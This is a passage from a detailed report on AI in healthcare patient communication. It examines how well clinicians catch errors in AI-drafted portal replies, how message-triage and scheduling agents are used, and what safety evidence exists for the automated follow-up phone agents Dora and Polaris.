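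So a lightly reviewed draft can be safer than a rushed reply. But the study used general questions, such as whether a patient can swim after surgery, and a short answer written without a draft easily leaves out something useful. The model also had little opportunity to overlook an emergency in a particular patient's message. In the study's example of how drafts shift advice, a draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair. The doctor would have said two weeks, but he left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

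### Why reviewers miss errors

In its summary of earlier research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias. People follow a tool's incorrect advice, and they overlook problems the tool did not flag. A physician who approves the outdated vaccination advice has done the first, and one who approves the stomach-virus reply has arguably done both.

Omissions are hard to catch because nothing in the draft looks wrong. To notice that a reply should have mentioned ketoacidosis, the physician has to return to the patient's message and work out a diagnosis, which is much of the effort the draft was supposed to save. The draft also has no correct version to compare it with, unlike a medical note made by speech recognition, which a reviewer can check against what the speaker said or meant to say. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors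 in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Omissions can't be the whole explanation, since most physicians also missed the typo. Effort is probably another part of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favorable view of AI. Chen's drafts were about five times as long as the handwritten replies, so they gave a busy reader far more to check. One of the ophthalmologists in India called the drafts "a maze of information".

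In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology images, experts gave up a correct judgment for a wrong AI suggestion in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure. But time pressure appeared to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% can't be compared with the 66.6% in the planted-error experiment, because the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

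Rare errors are also hard to catch because a clinician whose last 50 drafts were fine has learned that close reading usually finds nothing. Biro and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced vigilance in their experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

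Fluent writing is also often blamed for missed errors. It seems plausible that confident, well-written text makes people less suspicious, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly for generative models.

### How many errors reach patients

Suppose that clinicians use N drafts, that a share e of them contain a clinically important error, and that clinicians miss a share m of those errors. Then the expected number of faulty replies that reach patients is:

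- without review: N × e
- with review: N × e × m

If 1% of 10,000 drafts contain an important error, 100 faulty replies would reach patients without review. At the measured miss rate of 0.666, clinicians would catch about 33 of them, and about 67 would still reach patients.

N should count only the drafts that clinicians use, since a discarded draft can't harm anyone. For the same reason, e should be the error rate among used drafts, which at Stanford was lower than among unused drafts. Calculating each type of error separately is also better, because typos and missed emergencies have different rates and very different consequences, and adding them together hides the errors that matter most.

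The formula also shows that a better model can lose part of its benefit if clinicians check its drafts less carefully. If a new model halves e to 0.5% and m stays the same, 33 errors reach patients. If clinicians relax because the drafts are better, and m rises to 0.9, 45 errors reach patients. That is still fewer than 67, so the better model is worth having.

The 0.666 is a rough estimate because it comes from only 80 decisions, with 20 physicians each reviewing four errors. If those decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. It is probably larger, because decisions by the same physician are not fully independent.

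The miss rate may be lower in a clinic than in the simulation. The participants were answering fictitious messages, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. A physician who knows the child has diabetes, or who treated the same patient last month, is more likely to notice a bad reply. Clinicians in live trials have also been selective about drafts. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians seldom used them and almost always needed to edit them, while the physicians in the simulation had a draft for every message and strong reasons to get through the set.

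Other differences could make the simulation understate m instead. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained a planted error, probably a far higher share than clinicians meet in the drafts they use in a working day, and rarer errors may be harder to catch. The participants also knew that researchers would look at their replies, and they handled only 18 messages rather than an inbox that keeps refilling for months.

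I would not bet on which set of reasons wins.

A hospital could check whether its clinicians catch errors in AI drafts by having a second clinician count the errors left in a sample of sent replies that began as drafts.

### Whether weak review is a reason to drop it

Some people argue that if clinicians miss two-thirds of the errors, review accomplishes little and hospitals might as well let the model send its replies. Some evidence supports this argument. *First, do NOHARM* reports a randomized study of 101 generalist physicians. AI assistance improved their performance, but they often left out valuable recommendations from the AI and still scored lower than many AI systems alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two further randomized trials in which physicians working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

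Something similar could happen in a portal. When the ophthalmologists in India edited drafts directly, they made 39 deletions and only 14 additions. Most deletions probably made the answer clearer, but a physician who shortens a draft can also remove the sentence that tells the patient when to call an ambulance. The N × e × m formula doesn't account for edits that make a draft worse.

Still, the miss rate doesn't justify dropping review. Without review, m is 1, and the number of faulty replies in the example above rises from 67 to 100. Review that stops one error in three is poor, but it is better than none unless reviewers introduce about as many errors as they remove, and the planted-error experiment gives no sign that they do.

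The comparisons with AI working alone also rely on test cases, which usually supply the facts needed for an answer. A patient's message may leave out the most important fact, and the Dartmouth study found that models rarely ask for it. Dropping review could also mean that nobody reads the patient's message. A clinician who reviews the draft sees the message too, and can phone the parent of a vomiting child whatever the draft says.

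The miss rate does affect how much time clinicians must spend on review to stop one important error. With e at 1% and m at 0.666, they have to review about 300 drafts. At 31 seconds each, the median reading time with a draft in the UC San Diego trial, that takes a little over two and a half hours. That much time is easy to justify if the error is a missed blood clot, but hard to justify if it is a wrong clinic phone number. Weak review is therefore a decent argument for dropping the approval requirement where mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, but a bad one where a mistake could keep a sick patient at home.

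It also weakens the usual defense of drafting tools, which is that a clinician will check each draft. A hospital can't treat a draft as safe on that basis when the clinician may well approve its errors. In Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, Danielle Bitterman, the senior author of the oncology study, calls human review essential but says "it isn't a single solution."

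### Ways to improve review

Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, suggest that developers highlight critical parts of a draft, such as medication names, so that physicians check them. This might well have helped physicians catch the typo. It would have done little to help them notice the missing warning about ketoacidosis, because software can't highlight text that the draft doesn't contain. Highlighting may also draw attention away from the patient's message.

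A draft could cite the lab result or guideline behind each claim. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such a system with 46 physicians who answered dermatology questions. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers and citations. But the citations also made wrong answers more persuasive. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

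The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have been harder to reject even without them. Even so, a citation helps only if it supports the claim and the physician checks that it does.

Before showing the draft, the EHR could ask the clinician to choose how soon the patient needs care. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance on AI. This seems the most promising change for messages about symptoms, because it makes the clinician think about urgency, which the most dangerous drafts got wrong. But Chanda's physicians recorded their own answers first and still gave up a correct answer in about 35% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Deciding first also takes time, so a hospital would probably want to reserve it for messages that mention symptoms.

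A hospital could require clinicians to edit every AI draft before sending it. The planted-error experiment suggests this would achieve little, since many physicians edited the faulty drafts but left the errors in. A clinician in a hurry could also satisfy the rule with a trivial edit, such as changing the greeting.

Sharma and colleagues tried a variation in which doctors told the model what to change and then checked its revision. Raters judged these answers significantly less harmful than directly edited ones, although harmful ratings were rare in both groups (five and seven). But when the doctors made changes, they averaged 85 seconds per answer, compared with 52 seconds to write one from scratch.

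The Stanford checker, a second model, found 58% of specific errors when given similar past messages and the clinicians' replies, up from 29% without them. But 75 of its 134 flags in the validation sample were false alarms, and it was poor at spotting violations of local workflow rules, which are often unwritten. One physician supplied all the reference labels.

In the example of 10,000 drafts, a checker that finds 58% of errors could cut the number of errors reaching patients from 67 to about 28. This assumes that clinicians fix every error it flags and miss the rest at the same rate as before. Both assumptions are optimistic, because clinicians may start ignoring flags after enough false alarms and may read unflagged drafts less carefully.

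MedStar plans to use its training materials to warn clinicians about missed errors. This is sensible and cheap, but training alone is unlikely to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan that compared physicians who received some wrong AI advice with physicians who received only correct advice. According to Patel, who covered the trial in a newsletter, wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points from 84.9%, even though the physicians had training in AI and could ignore the advice. Because every physician in the trial had training, it can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done, so Patel goes too far in concluding that education isn't the problem.

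## Sorting, scheduling and billing without a human check

Health systems still require a clinician to approve drafted replies, but they have dropped the approval step for other work. Software now sets the order in which doctors see messages, moves appointments and explains bills, and nobody checks the individual decisions before they take effect. Mistakes in this kind of work often do little harm, which is the usual justification for skipping the check, but that depends on the software detecting when a request is not purely administrative.

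### How Permanente's tool moves urgent messages up

The Southern California Permanente Medical Group has more than 8,000 physicians and cares for 4.9 million Kaiser Permanente members. Before 2023, its patients picked a category for each message, and doctors received the messages in the order they arrived. Becker's Hospital Review gives an example of how this could go wrong, in which a patient chose "medication refill" but mentioned chest pain in the text.

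In March 2023 the group introduced its Smart Messaging Tool, which uses natural language processing (software that analyzes ordinary writing) to label each message by topic. Some labels mark a message as high-acuity, meaning the patient may need care quickly, and the tool moves those messages to the top of the inbox.

Classifiers of this kind generally compute a score for each label and apply the label if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real emergencies but also flags more harmless messages. Permanente's developers chose to "tolerate higher false-positive rates for high-acuity labels", according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*. They reasoned that missing a patient who is short of breath is much worse than opening a harmless message early.

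The group's study, published in JAMA Network Open in January 2026, covered more than 3 million messages from over a million patients during the tool's first two years. The tool classified messages with 81% accuracy, compared with 44% for the old system, and the median response time for high-acuity messages fell from 22 hours to 5.

It isn't clear what the 5-hour figure measures. Becker's calls it response time, while Permanente Medicine's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top* calls it the time clinicians took to "receive and read" the messages. If the second description is right, patients waited longer than 5 hours for an answer. The group also runs a central hub where clinicians answer many kinds of portal messages, and TechTarget credits the hub and the tool together with helping the group manage its messages. Extra staff would shorten waits even if the sorting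 were no better, so the tool may not account for the whole 17-hour improvement.

### When an urgent message ranks low

The 81% figure doesn't measure how many urgent messages the tool misses, because accuracy counts every wrong label equally, whether the tool flags a mild rash as urgent or labels a stroke as routine. The developers accepted extra false alarms, so some of the remaining 19% are routine messages that a doctor read sooner than necessary.

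Recall, also called sensitivity, matters more for a patient than accuracy. It is the share of urgent messages that the tool flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are urgent. One tool misses 5 of them and mislabels 185 other messages. Another misses 40 and mislabels 150 others. Both are 81% accurate, but the first has a recall of 90% and the second a recall of 20%.

If the tool fails to flag an urgent message, the patient is worse off than when messages were read in order of arrival, because the message now also waits behind flagged messages that arrive later. If a message about a weak arm is tenth in line and the tool flags 15 newer messages before the doctor reaches it, it drops to 25th. The doctor may also assume that anything without a flag can wait until tomorrow, which is a form of automation bias.

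The tool only changes the order of messages, so someone eventually reads and answers every one, but they discover the tool's mistake only after the delay. The group monitors the tool for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the messages change, and recalibrates it when needed. This can reveal a pattern of missed messages, but it doesn't help the patient who is waiting. If the study used the tool's own labels to decide which messages were high-acuity, the 5-hour median leaves out the messages the tool missed.

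Even a correctly flagged message may be read too late. Khang Nguyen, a senior physician at the group, gave Becker's the example of a patient who writes that they can't move their arm and doesn't know how little time they have to get to an emergency room. Doctors generally have to give clot-dissolving drugs within about four and a half hours of the first stroke symptoms, and the median wait for high-acuity messages is 5 hours. The portal already has a disclaimer about when to seek emergency care, but a specific warning to call 911, shown as soon as the patient presses send, would probably help this patient more than moving the message to the top of the inbox.

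AI sorting should be compared with sorting by unaided people, which is also imperfect. Medical Economics describes an analysis of 3.6 million messages to primary care clinicians at Mass General Brigham. Clinicians personally answered 38.7% of messages that opened with their last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting. Patients who use a doctor's name may know that doctor better, so the greeting itself may not be the cause. Still, a greeting seems unlikely to reflect medical need.

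### Labels for nurses at Duke, clearer messages at Vanderbilt

Duke's endocrinology division uses a language model to label the hundreds of portal messages it receives each week, but triage nurses still read all of them before they reach physicians. The nurses see the predicted category before opening a message, so they can handle similar requests together and look for urgent ones first.

According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which helped build the system, average turnaround fell from about three days to roughly one. This is the team's own observation, and its formal evaluation was still under way in February 2026. Some outside evidence suggests that labels alone save time. *Natural language processing (NLP) model sped up patient message management* (Xi, 2025) summarizes a study by Anderson and colleagues in which staff with labels responded to new messages and finished conversations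 sooner than staff without them.

A wrong label does little harm at Duke as long as a nurse opens the message anyway. In February 2026, Duke was still working with Epic to route messages about scheduling, forms and prior authorizations (an insurer's approval before treatment) without a nurse. The label would then determine whether a nurse sees the message. If a patient with diabetes asked for a new appointment "because my sugars have been over 400 all week", the message could end up in a clerk's queue.

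Kaiser's program in Northern California already routes messages this way, and Liu and colleagues list teleservice representatives and medical assistants among the recipients. Not everyone in these roles is trained to recognize an emergency.

Vanderbilt uses an AI assistant to improve patients' messages before anyone sorts them. The assistant went live at one primary care clinic on April 1, 2026, with more clinics to follow. A patient who selects "medical question" in the portal can choose to answer a few follow-up questions from the assistant, which then drafts a fuller message. The patient can edit the draft, stop the questions or send the original wording. Vanderbilt Health says the assistant uses an OpenAI model and the health system's own triage protocols, and that it gives no medical advice.

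*Using large language model to guide patients* (2024) gives the example of a patient who asks for a COVID-19 antiviral but doesn't say when the symptoms began. The clinician can't tell whether the patient qualifies and has to write back. The paper cites a review of 5 million messages in which about 30% of threads ran to three or more messages.

At Vanderbilt the patient reviews the draft before it goes out. This is a useful check because patients know their own symptoms and can easily spot a false statement about them, but they are less likely to notice that the assistant never asked an important question. The assistant starts only when the patient selects "medical question", so it presumably won't help someone who mentions a symptom in a scheduling request.

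### Agents that complete the transaction

Scheduling and billing agents complete patients' requests themselves. Some answer phone calls, and several others run inside MyChart as part of Emmie, Epic's assistant for patients, which also uses the patient's chart to answer health questions.

Becker's Hospital Review gives results for Emmie at Ochsner and Rush in its report on the launch at Community Health Network. MyChart, Epic's site for patients, describes the billing agent in more detail. Three articles cover the phone and web agents: Becker's *Washington hospital deploys AI agents to streamline patient access*, a Becker's article on health systems' use of agents, and HealthTech's *Moving Toward a More Seamless Patient Experience With AI* (2026). All the figures below come from vendors or the health systems themselves, not from independent evaluations.

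| Health system | What the agent does | Reported result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochsner Health, New Orleans | Reschedules appointments | More than 14,900 appointments moved, nearly 750 staff hours saved | Epic or Ochsner |
| Rush, Chicago | Itemizes bills, helps patients pay and apply for financial assistance | Billing messages to customer service down 58% | Epic or Rush |
| Community Health Network, Indianapolis | Guides patients to booking | None yet (launched July 2026) | – |
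| Overlake, near Seattle | Handles requests to reset MyChart passwords | 51% of requests automated within four months | News release on its deal with the vendor Hyro |
| Intermountain Health, Salt Lake City | Cancels, reschedules and confirms appointments in the call center | No figure for appointments | – |
| Medical University of South Carolina (MUSC) | Changes appointments, takes payments, answers billing and refill questions by phone | More than 624,000 calls a year | MUSC |

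The Ochsner figures come to about three minutes of staff time per appointment, which is believable for a short phone call. They don't include the time staff spent fixing bookings that went wrong.

The Rush figure is harder to interpret. Epic's site gives an earlier drop of 50% in messages to customer service, after more than 3,000 conversations with the billing agent. A drop could mean that patients got their answers, or that some gave up or phoned instead. Rush could find out by counting phone calls about bills over the same period and asking patients whether their question was resolved.

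At Overlake, a password reset used to take seven minutes of a staff member's time and cost about $11.65. If the agent handles 510 of every 1,000 requests and staff handle the rest, it saves about 60 staff hours and $5,900, before subtracting the cost of the agent.

MUSC's agent, Emily, handles an average of about 1,700 calls a day. It doesn't necessarily resolve all of them, because part of its job is to send callers to the right department. When it changes an appointment, it updates the patient's record in Epic directly, even if the patient isn't logged in. MUSC tested Emily for more than a year before launch.

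### Why executives allow autonomy here

Executives justify this division of labor by how much error they can accept. Eric Shelley, a vice president of information services at Northwestern Medicine, told Becker's Hospital Review that in high-stakes clinical work "error tolerance is essentially zero", while for administrative and technical tasks "we can accommodate a reasonable error tolerance". Jane Moran, the chief information officer at Mass General Brigham, said that because these tools can influence patient care, "we haven't broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents yet".

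Letting an AI agent act without a human check makes sense for most bookings, since patients will probably notice a wrong date and staff can fix it. Patients are also more willing to accept AI for logistics than for medical advice. The work is repetitive, and an agent can help patients in the evening if the call center closes at 5 p.m.

But the executives' argument depends on someone noticing a mistake in time to correct it, and calling a task administrative doesn't ensure that. If an agent resets a password for the wrong caller, a stranger can read the patient's medical record, and the hospital can't undo that. If a billing agent wrongly tells a patient that they don't qualify for financial assistance, the patient may believe it and pay. In both cases, the patient may never know there was an error to report.

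Outgoing messages can also mix administrative and clinical content. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes agents at Advocate Health that automate parts of infusion scheduling and send MyChart messages to prepare patients for treatment. Telling a patient what time to arrive is administrative, but an instruction in the same message about which medicines to skip that morning would be clinical.

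### A rescheduling request that mentions chest pain

Suppose a patient writes to a scheduling agent: "Can you move Thursday's appointment to next week? My chest has been tight since yesterday and I don't feel up to the drive."

The agent can do what the patient asked after reading only the first sentence, but to keep the patient safe it has to check the whole message for symptoms, including ones described indirectly, such as "it feels like someone is sitting on me". It has to distinguish current symptoms from old ones, because a patient who can't do mornings "since my heart attack last year" may just want an afternoon slot. It should also consider what the appointment is for, since postponing a heart check-up could be risky even if the patient mentions no symptoms. If it finds a possible emergency, it has to stop the booking, tell the patient to call 911 and bring in a nurse.

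If the agent misses the symptom, it moves the appointment, sends a confirmation and closes the request. The hospital counts this as a success, and no one on staff has a reason to look at it. The patient may be reassured, because they told the clinic about their chest and got a reply. They might not speak to a clinician until the appointment, which the agent has delayed by a week.

This is worse than the equivalent mistake by Permanente's sorting tool, because possibly nobody reads the message, whereas a person eventually reads a misranked one. A human scheduler might miss the symptom too, but most people would react to the words "my chest has been tight".

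Permanente built a booking tool with this problem in mind. Patients describe what they need in a free-text box, and its Intelligent Navigator recommends an appointment, a refill request or another next step. According to Nguyen in *Transforming the patient navigation experience starts at the digital front door*, the tool immediately connects patients to a nurse if their text mentions chest pain.

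*Intuitive AI portal "drives" patients where they need to go* (Lubell, 2026) reports that the tool identified high-risk symptoms with 96% recall, and that 97.5% of its alerts were correct. The results come from a study of 3 million encounters by the tool's own developers. At 96% recall, 4 of every 100 patients with high-risk symptoms would go on to ordinary booking. The tool was less accurate at choosing the right kind of care, at 81.9% according to Lubell and 88% according to TechTarget's *Kaiser's AI patient portal success hinges on quality checks*. So it seems to be better at recognizing danger, which matters more, than at ordinary navigation.

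Other tools do far worse on messages from other patients. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 13 configurations of AI tools on 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. They excluded messages that were only about scheduling, billing or refills, but would have kept a refill request that also mentioned a clinical complaint such as chest pain. Three physicians independently reviewed each message, and 165 messages (8.2%) contained a hazard according to the final labels.

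Of those 165 hazards, GPT-5.5 found 53, Claude Opus 4.7 found 49 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 3, although they were instructed to err toward escalation. Showing the models similar, correctly labeled messages didn't help. GPT-5.5 then found 43 hazards, Claude 36 and Gemini 4. No tool or combination of tools met the researchers' minimum for working without a clinician, which was to catch at least 80% of hazards and correctly clear at least 80% of harmless messages.

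Some combinations caught most hazards, but only by flagging most of the inbox. One caught 85.5% and sent 729 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician, and another caught 93.9% and sent 878. The second would spare clinicians only about one message in eight, and it would still miss 5 hazards per 1,000 messages.

Several things could explain the gap between these results and Permanente's. The hazards in the Medicaid study included worsening substance use and mental health problems, which are harder to recognize than chest pain. Its patients often wrote informally and were unusually ill, averaging about four emergency department visits a year. People using a booking tool are also more likely to focus their message on the symptom. Permanente's 96% may therefore not hold for another hospital's patients or for a different model. Several of the Medicaid study's researchers work at Waymark, a San Francisco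 company, but no tool they tested performed well.

The difference matters at the scale of these deployments. If, for illustration, 1 in 1,000 of Ochsner's 14,900 rescheduling requests mentioned an urgent symptom, that would be about 15 patients. A check with 96% recall would probably miss one or none of them, while one that performed like GPT-5.5 in the Medicaid study would miss about 10. Refill requests are probably riskier, since the software in Northern California flagged nearly one in ten medication messages as emergent.

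A hospital can reduce the risk without giving up the automation. It could run a separate symptom check on every request before the agent changes anything, with a low threshold like Permanente's, and send any doubtful request to a nurse. The false alarms would be less of a burden than in the Medicaid study if most scheduling requests contain no clinical content. A nurse could also read a sample of the requests that the agent closed, to find out how often the check fails. This review would help the patient with the tight chest only if the nurse read that request the same day.

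Escalation also requires someone to be available to take the call. MUSC wanted its phone agent partly because its call center was open only from 9 to 5. If a caller mentions chest pain at 2 a.m., the agent can tell them to call 911, but it can transfer them to a nurse only if the hospital has one on duty.

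## Automated clinical phone calls to patients

A clinical voice agent phones patients and asks about symptoms such as chest pain, whereas a scheduling agent only has to notice them if a caller mentions them. It might call someone who has just gone home after treatment for heart failure, ask about breathlessness and medicines, answer questions and report to the care team. Nobody can approve what it says beforehand, because the patient hears each sentence almost as soon as the software produces it. Safety therefore depends on what the agent may discuss, when it hands the call over to a person and what staff check afterwards.

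### How a voice agent runs a call

Speech recognition turns the patient's words into text, a model chooses a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. One of the most detailed descriptions comes from Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024), in *Polaris*. Polaris is a voice agent made by the US company Hippocratic AI, and its first version ran a call roughly like this:

1. **Identity check.** The agent asks for the patient's full name and either their date of birth or their record number. A separate component compares the answers with a database. The model that does the talking receives the patient's record only if they match, so it can't read anything from the record to a stranger who picks up. After a few failed attempts, it ends the call.
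2. **Scripted questions.** For heart failure, the agent goes through the patient's medicines and doses and asks about breathlessness, chest pain and swelling. It also asks whether the patient has gained more than 2 pounds in a day or 5 in a week, which can mean that fluid is building up.
3. **Open conversation.** The patient can ask questions or change the subject. A second model tracks which items on the script are finished and reminds the talking model of the rest.
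4. **Handover.** Another model looks for answers that a person needs to deal with. Depending on the problem, the agent transfers the call or promises to tell the care team.
5. **Written record.** Software summarizes the call and fills in fields in the EHR.

The talking model controls when the call moves to the next item, and the tracking model only records the change. The developers chose this design because the two models could differ on whether a topic was finished, which would leave the call stuck. However, the talking model can move on before the patient has properly answered.

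Phone calls also carry a risk of speech recognition errors that portal messages don't. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), Hippocratic AI gives the example of software that hears the Spanish "sí" (yes) as the letter "C". If the software mishears a dose, the model can give the wrong advice even when its reasoning is sound. Polaris therefore repeats important details, such as medicine names and dates, and asks the patient to confirm them.

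### Dora's first accuracy study

Dora, made by the Oxford company Ufonia, phones patients about three weeks after cataract surgery. It asks about redness, pain, vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks drifting across their vision). Patients can also ask questions. *Safety and Acceptability of a Natural Language Artificial Intelligence Assistant*, the plan for an early study of Dora, mentions questions about when to drive, swim and stop using eye drops. Each call ends with a result of "no concerns" or "potential concerns".

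The versions of Dora in the published studies don't compose their own sentences. According to *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a classifier matches each answer to one of a fixed set of meanings, such as "red eye", and rules then choose the next line. If the classifier's confidence is low, Dora asks the patient to repeat the answer, up to twice. If Dora still lacks an answer, or the patient asks something it can't handle, the call is classed as "potential concerns".

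Dora can say only a limited number of lines, so clinicians can approve them all before it calls anyone, but they can't approve in advance how it will interpret a patient's answer.

*Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (2024) reports on calls that Dora, an AI assistant, made to 202 patients who had surgery at two UK hospitals in 2021 and early 2022. An ophthalmologist listened to each call live and decided independently whether the patient needed further review. Dora flagged 94% of the patients the ophthalmologist wanted to review (its sensitivity) and cleared 86% of those the ophthalmologist would have cleared (its specificity). These figures imply that the ophthalmologist wanted to review about 70 patients and that Dora missed four of them.

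None of those four needed further review when a clinician called them back. But Dora cleared 117 patients in total, and 11 of them later needed an unexpected change in their care. The ophthalmologist had cleared all 11 as well. So Dora did nearly as well as a specialist listening to the same call, but both missed problems. The 94% measures agreement with that specialist, so it would be a poor estimate of what share of eye problems Dora detects.

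The study is also dated, since it tested the first version of Dora. A specialist was on the line and could step in. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review, concludes that the results justify further trials but do not establish that calls can replace postoperative visits in general.

### Later results, with and without an eye examination

*Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (Higham, Sideri and colleagues, 2026) followed patients after two English hospitals made Dora part of normal care in 2022. Of 1,580 eligible patients, 1,213 completed the call (1,269 in the abstract). Dora cleared 767 and flagged 446.

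Four of the 767 cleared patients (0.5%) needed an unexpected change in treatment within two weeks. The abstract gives 0.3%, which matches the two patients who came in without an appointment but leaves out the two whose problems emerged at planned visits.

The paper also reports that Dora was right about 99.5% of the patients it cleared. This is less impressive than it looks, because only about 79 of the 1,213 patients had a known problem. Clearing everyone without phoning them would have been right about 93% of the time. The researchers could also find a problem only if the patient came back to the same hospital, and 647 of the 767 cleared patients had no review there in the three months the researchers checked.

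A call at three weeks is also too early to catch some complications. Swelling at the center of the retina, the most common cause of unexpected treatment changes, typically appears four to six weeks after surgery. Over three months, at least 12 cleared patients needed treatment changes after unplanned visits. Higham and colleagues suggest a second call at six weeks, which would add little staff time.

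Only 75 of the 446 patients Dora flagged turned out to need treatment or other action, so about five in six callbacks were unnecessary in hindsight. Dora still saved staff many calls in Buckinghamshire, where a nurse or doctor used to phone every patient. But Oxford used to discharge about two-thirds of its patients on the day of surgery without planned hospital follow-up, so some of its callbacks were probably new work.

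The study by Wanten and colleagues in Maastricht, in the Netherlands, has a better comparison. Its 105 patients received Dutch-language calls one and four weeks after surgery, in addition to usual care. In the first week, 87 patients also had a phone consultation with a clinician. Dora flagged 51 of them, while the clinician had concerns about only one. Dora had flagged that patient, so its reported sensitivity of 100% is based on a single case.

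At four weeks, the study compared Dora's decisions with an examination in the clinic. Dora had cleared four patients who turned out to need a change in care. Three had no symptoms, but the examination found inflammation inside the eye, and one of them also had a leftover piece of the old lens. The fourth had double vision that came from the other eye. More accurate speech recognition would not have found the three cases without symptoms, because those patients had nothing to report.

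Another error came from a safety feature. Two patients told Dora that they had new floaters, but it didn't register their answers. It asked again, as designed, and both said no, so it recorded that they had none.

Both later studies passed peer review, but several of their authors work for Ufonia. In Maastricht, clinicians judged the recordings without seeing Dora's conclusions, which reduces the risk of bias.

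### Polaris, where one model talks and others check

Polaris composes its own sentences, so clinicians can't approve them all beforehand. The 2026 version instead runs more than 30 other models alongside the one that talks to the patient. They check for overdoses, unusual test results and over-the-counter medicines that are unsafe for a particular patient, such as Advil for someone with chronic kidney disease.

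Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) explain that some checks delay the reply until they finish, while others run in the background to keep the conversation moving. The result of a background check reaches the talking model only on a later turn, so the patient may already have heard a mistake that the agent then has to correct. According to Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), the newer version pauses to verify before it takes a sensitive action.

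The checkers send instructions and the talking model produces the wording, so the checkers also can't rewrite what the patient hears, at least in the 2024 design. In one simulated call, a patient reports a blood pressure of 140 over 90 and blames the miso soup he ate. One checker flags both numbers as high, and another instructs the agent to say that it will inform the care team. The agent replies that salty food can raise blood pressure temporarily and that it will pass this on, without saying outright that the reading is too high. This is probably harmless, since the care team will find out, but the same softening could matter if the patient needed to act at once.

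The extra models seem to help, according to the company's own figures. The talking model alone made errors about medications at a rate of 3.1%, compared with 0.01% for the whole system. The rate of errors about when to involve a human fell from 7.4% to 0.07%. GPT-4o also did worse than Polaris in the company's comparison, but it is too old to be a good guide to current alternatives.

### What Hippocratic AI's tests can and can't show

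Hippocratic AI ran the main safety tests itself. It had 6,527 US clinicians, nearly all nurses, assess 306,965 conversations across four versions of the system. The clinicians talked to the agent and flagged anything that seemed unsafe. The company's own nurses then reviewed the flags, and physicians decided the difficult cases. The share of advice that was correct rose from about 80% to 99.58%, and the final version made no errors that the reviewers thought could cause severe harm.

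This is far more testing than most medical AI gets, but it has serious limits. The reviewers worked from what the clinicians had flagged, so if a clinician didn't notice that the agent had left out a warning, the advice would count as correct. This could happen often, judging by the physicians who missed most of the errors planted in AI drafts.

Simulated patients are also easier to talk to than real ones. A nurse playing a patient with heart failure knows that swollen ankles matter, while a real patient might say only that their shoes don't fit, an example the developers use in training. Real patients may also be frightened or hard of hearing, or leave the television on. Because simulated patients aren't actually sick, the tests can't measure whether real patients follow the advice or end up back in the hospital.

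If testers find no severely harmful errors in n independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The company's reported margin of error implies roughly 60,000 conversations with the final version, which gives an upper limit of 1 in 20,000. The company says Polaris has made more than 10 million real patient calls. At the upper limit, up to 500 of them could have contained such an error. The true number may well be zero, but the simulations can't establish that.

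The company also rates 99.9% of Polaris's advice on live calls as correct and says the remaining errors caused no harm. It gives human clinicians a score of 81.16% on equivalent tasks. I find that comparison hard to accept because hospitals would have noticed if nurses gave wrong advice in almost one case in five. The scoring probably penalizes deviations that don't matter in practice.

The share of calls that Polaris sent to a person, either at once or for review within 24 hours, fell from 3.40% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. The company presents this as fewer unnecessary transfers. Its 0.07% error rate for these decisions seems to support that, but any error rate across all calls looks small because most calls never need a person. In 100,000 calls, 0.77% is 770 handovers and 0.07% is 70 errors. If all 70 errors were missed cases and all 770 handovers were necessary, Polaris would have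 missed about 8% of the patients who needed a person.

Dora flagged 37% of completed calls in England, almost 50 times Polaris's rate. The two agents make different kinds of calls, and Dora phones only patients who have just had surgery, so neither rate is obviously wrong. A hospital choosing a voice agent should ask how many patients it failed to hand over and how those failures were detected.

### Calls after discharge and before procedures

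HonorHealth, a health system in Arizona, uses AI agents for testing before surgical admission and for follow-up after discharge. Jim Whitfill, its chief transformation officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that patients had been surprisingly accepting and that staff could care for more people with the same resources. He also said the agents are "not yet scaling outside of their departments". The article doesn't specify whether the agents phone patients or write to them, and it gives no figures on errors or readmissions.

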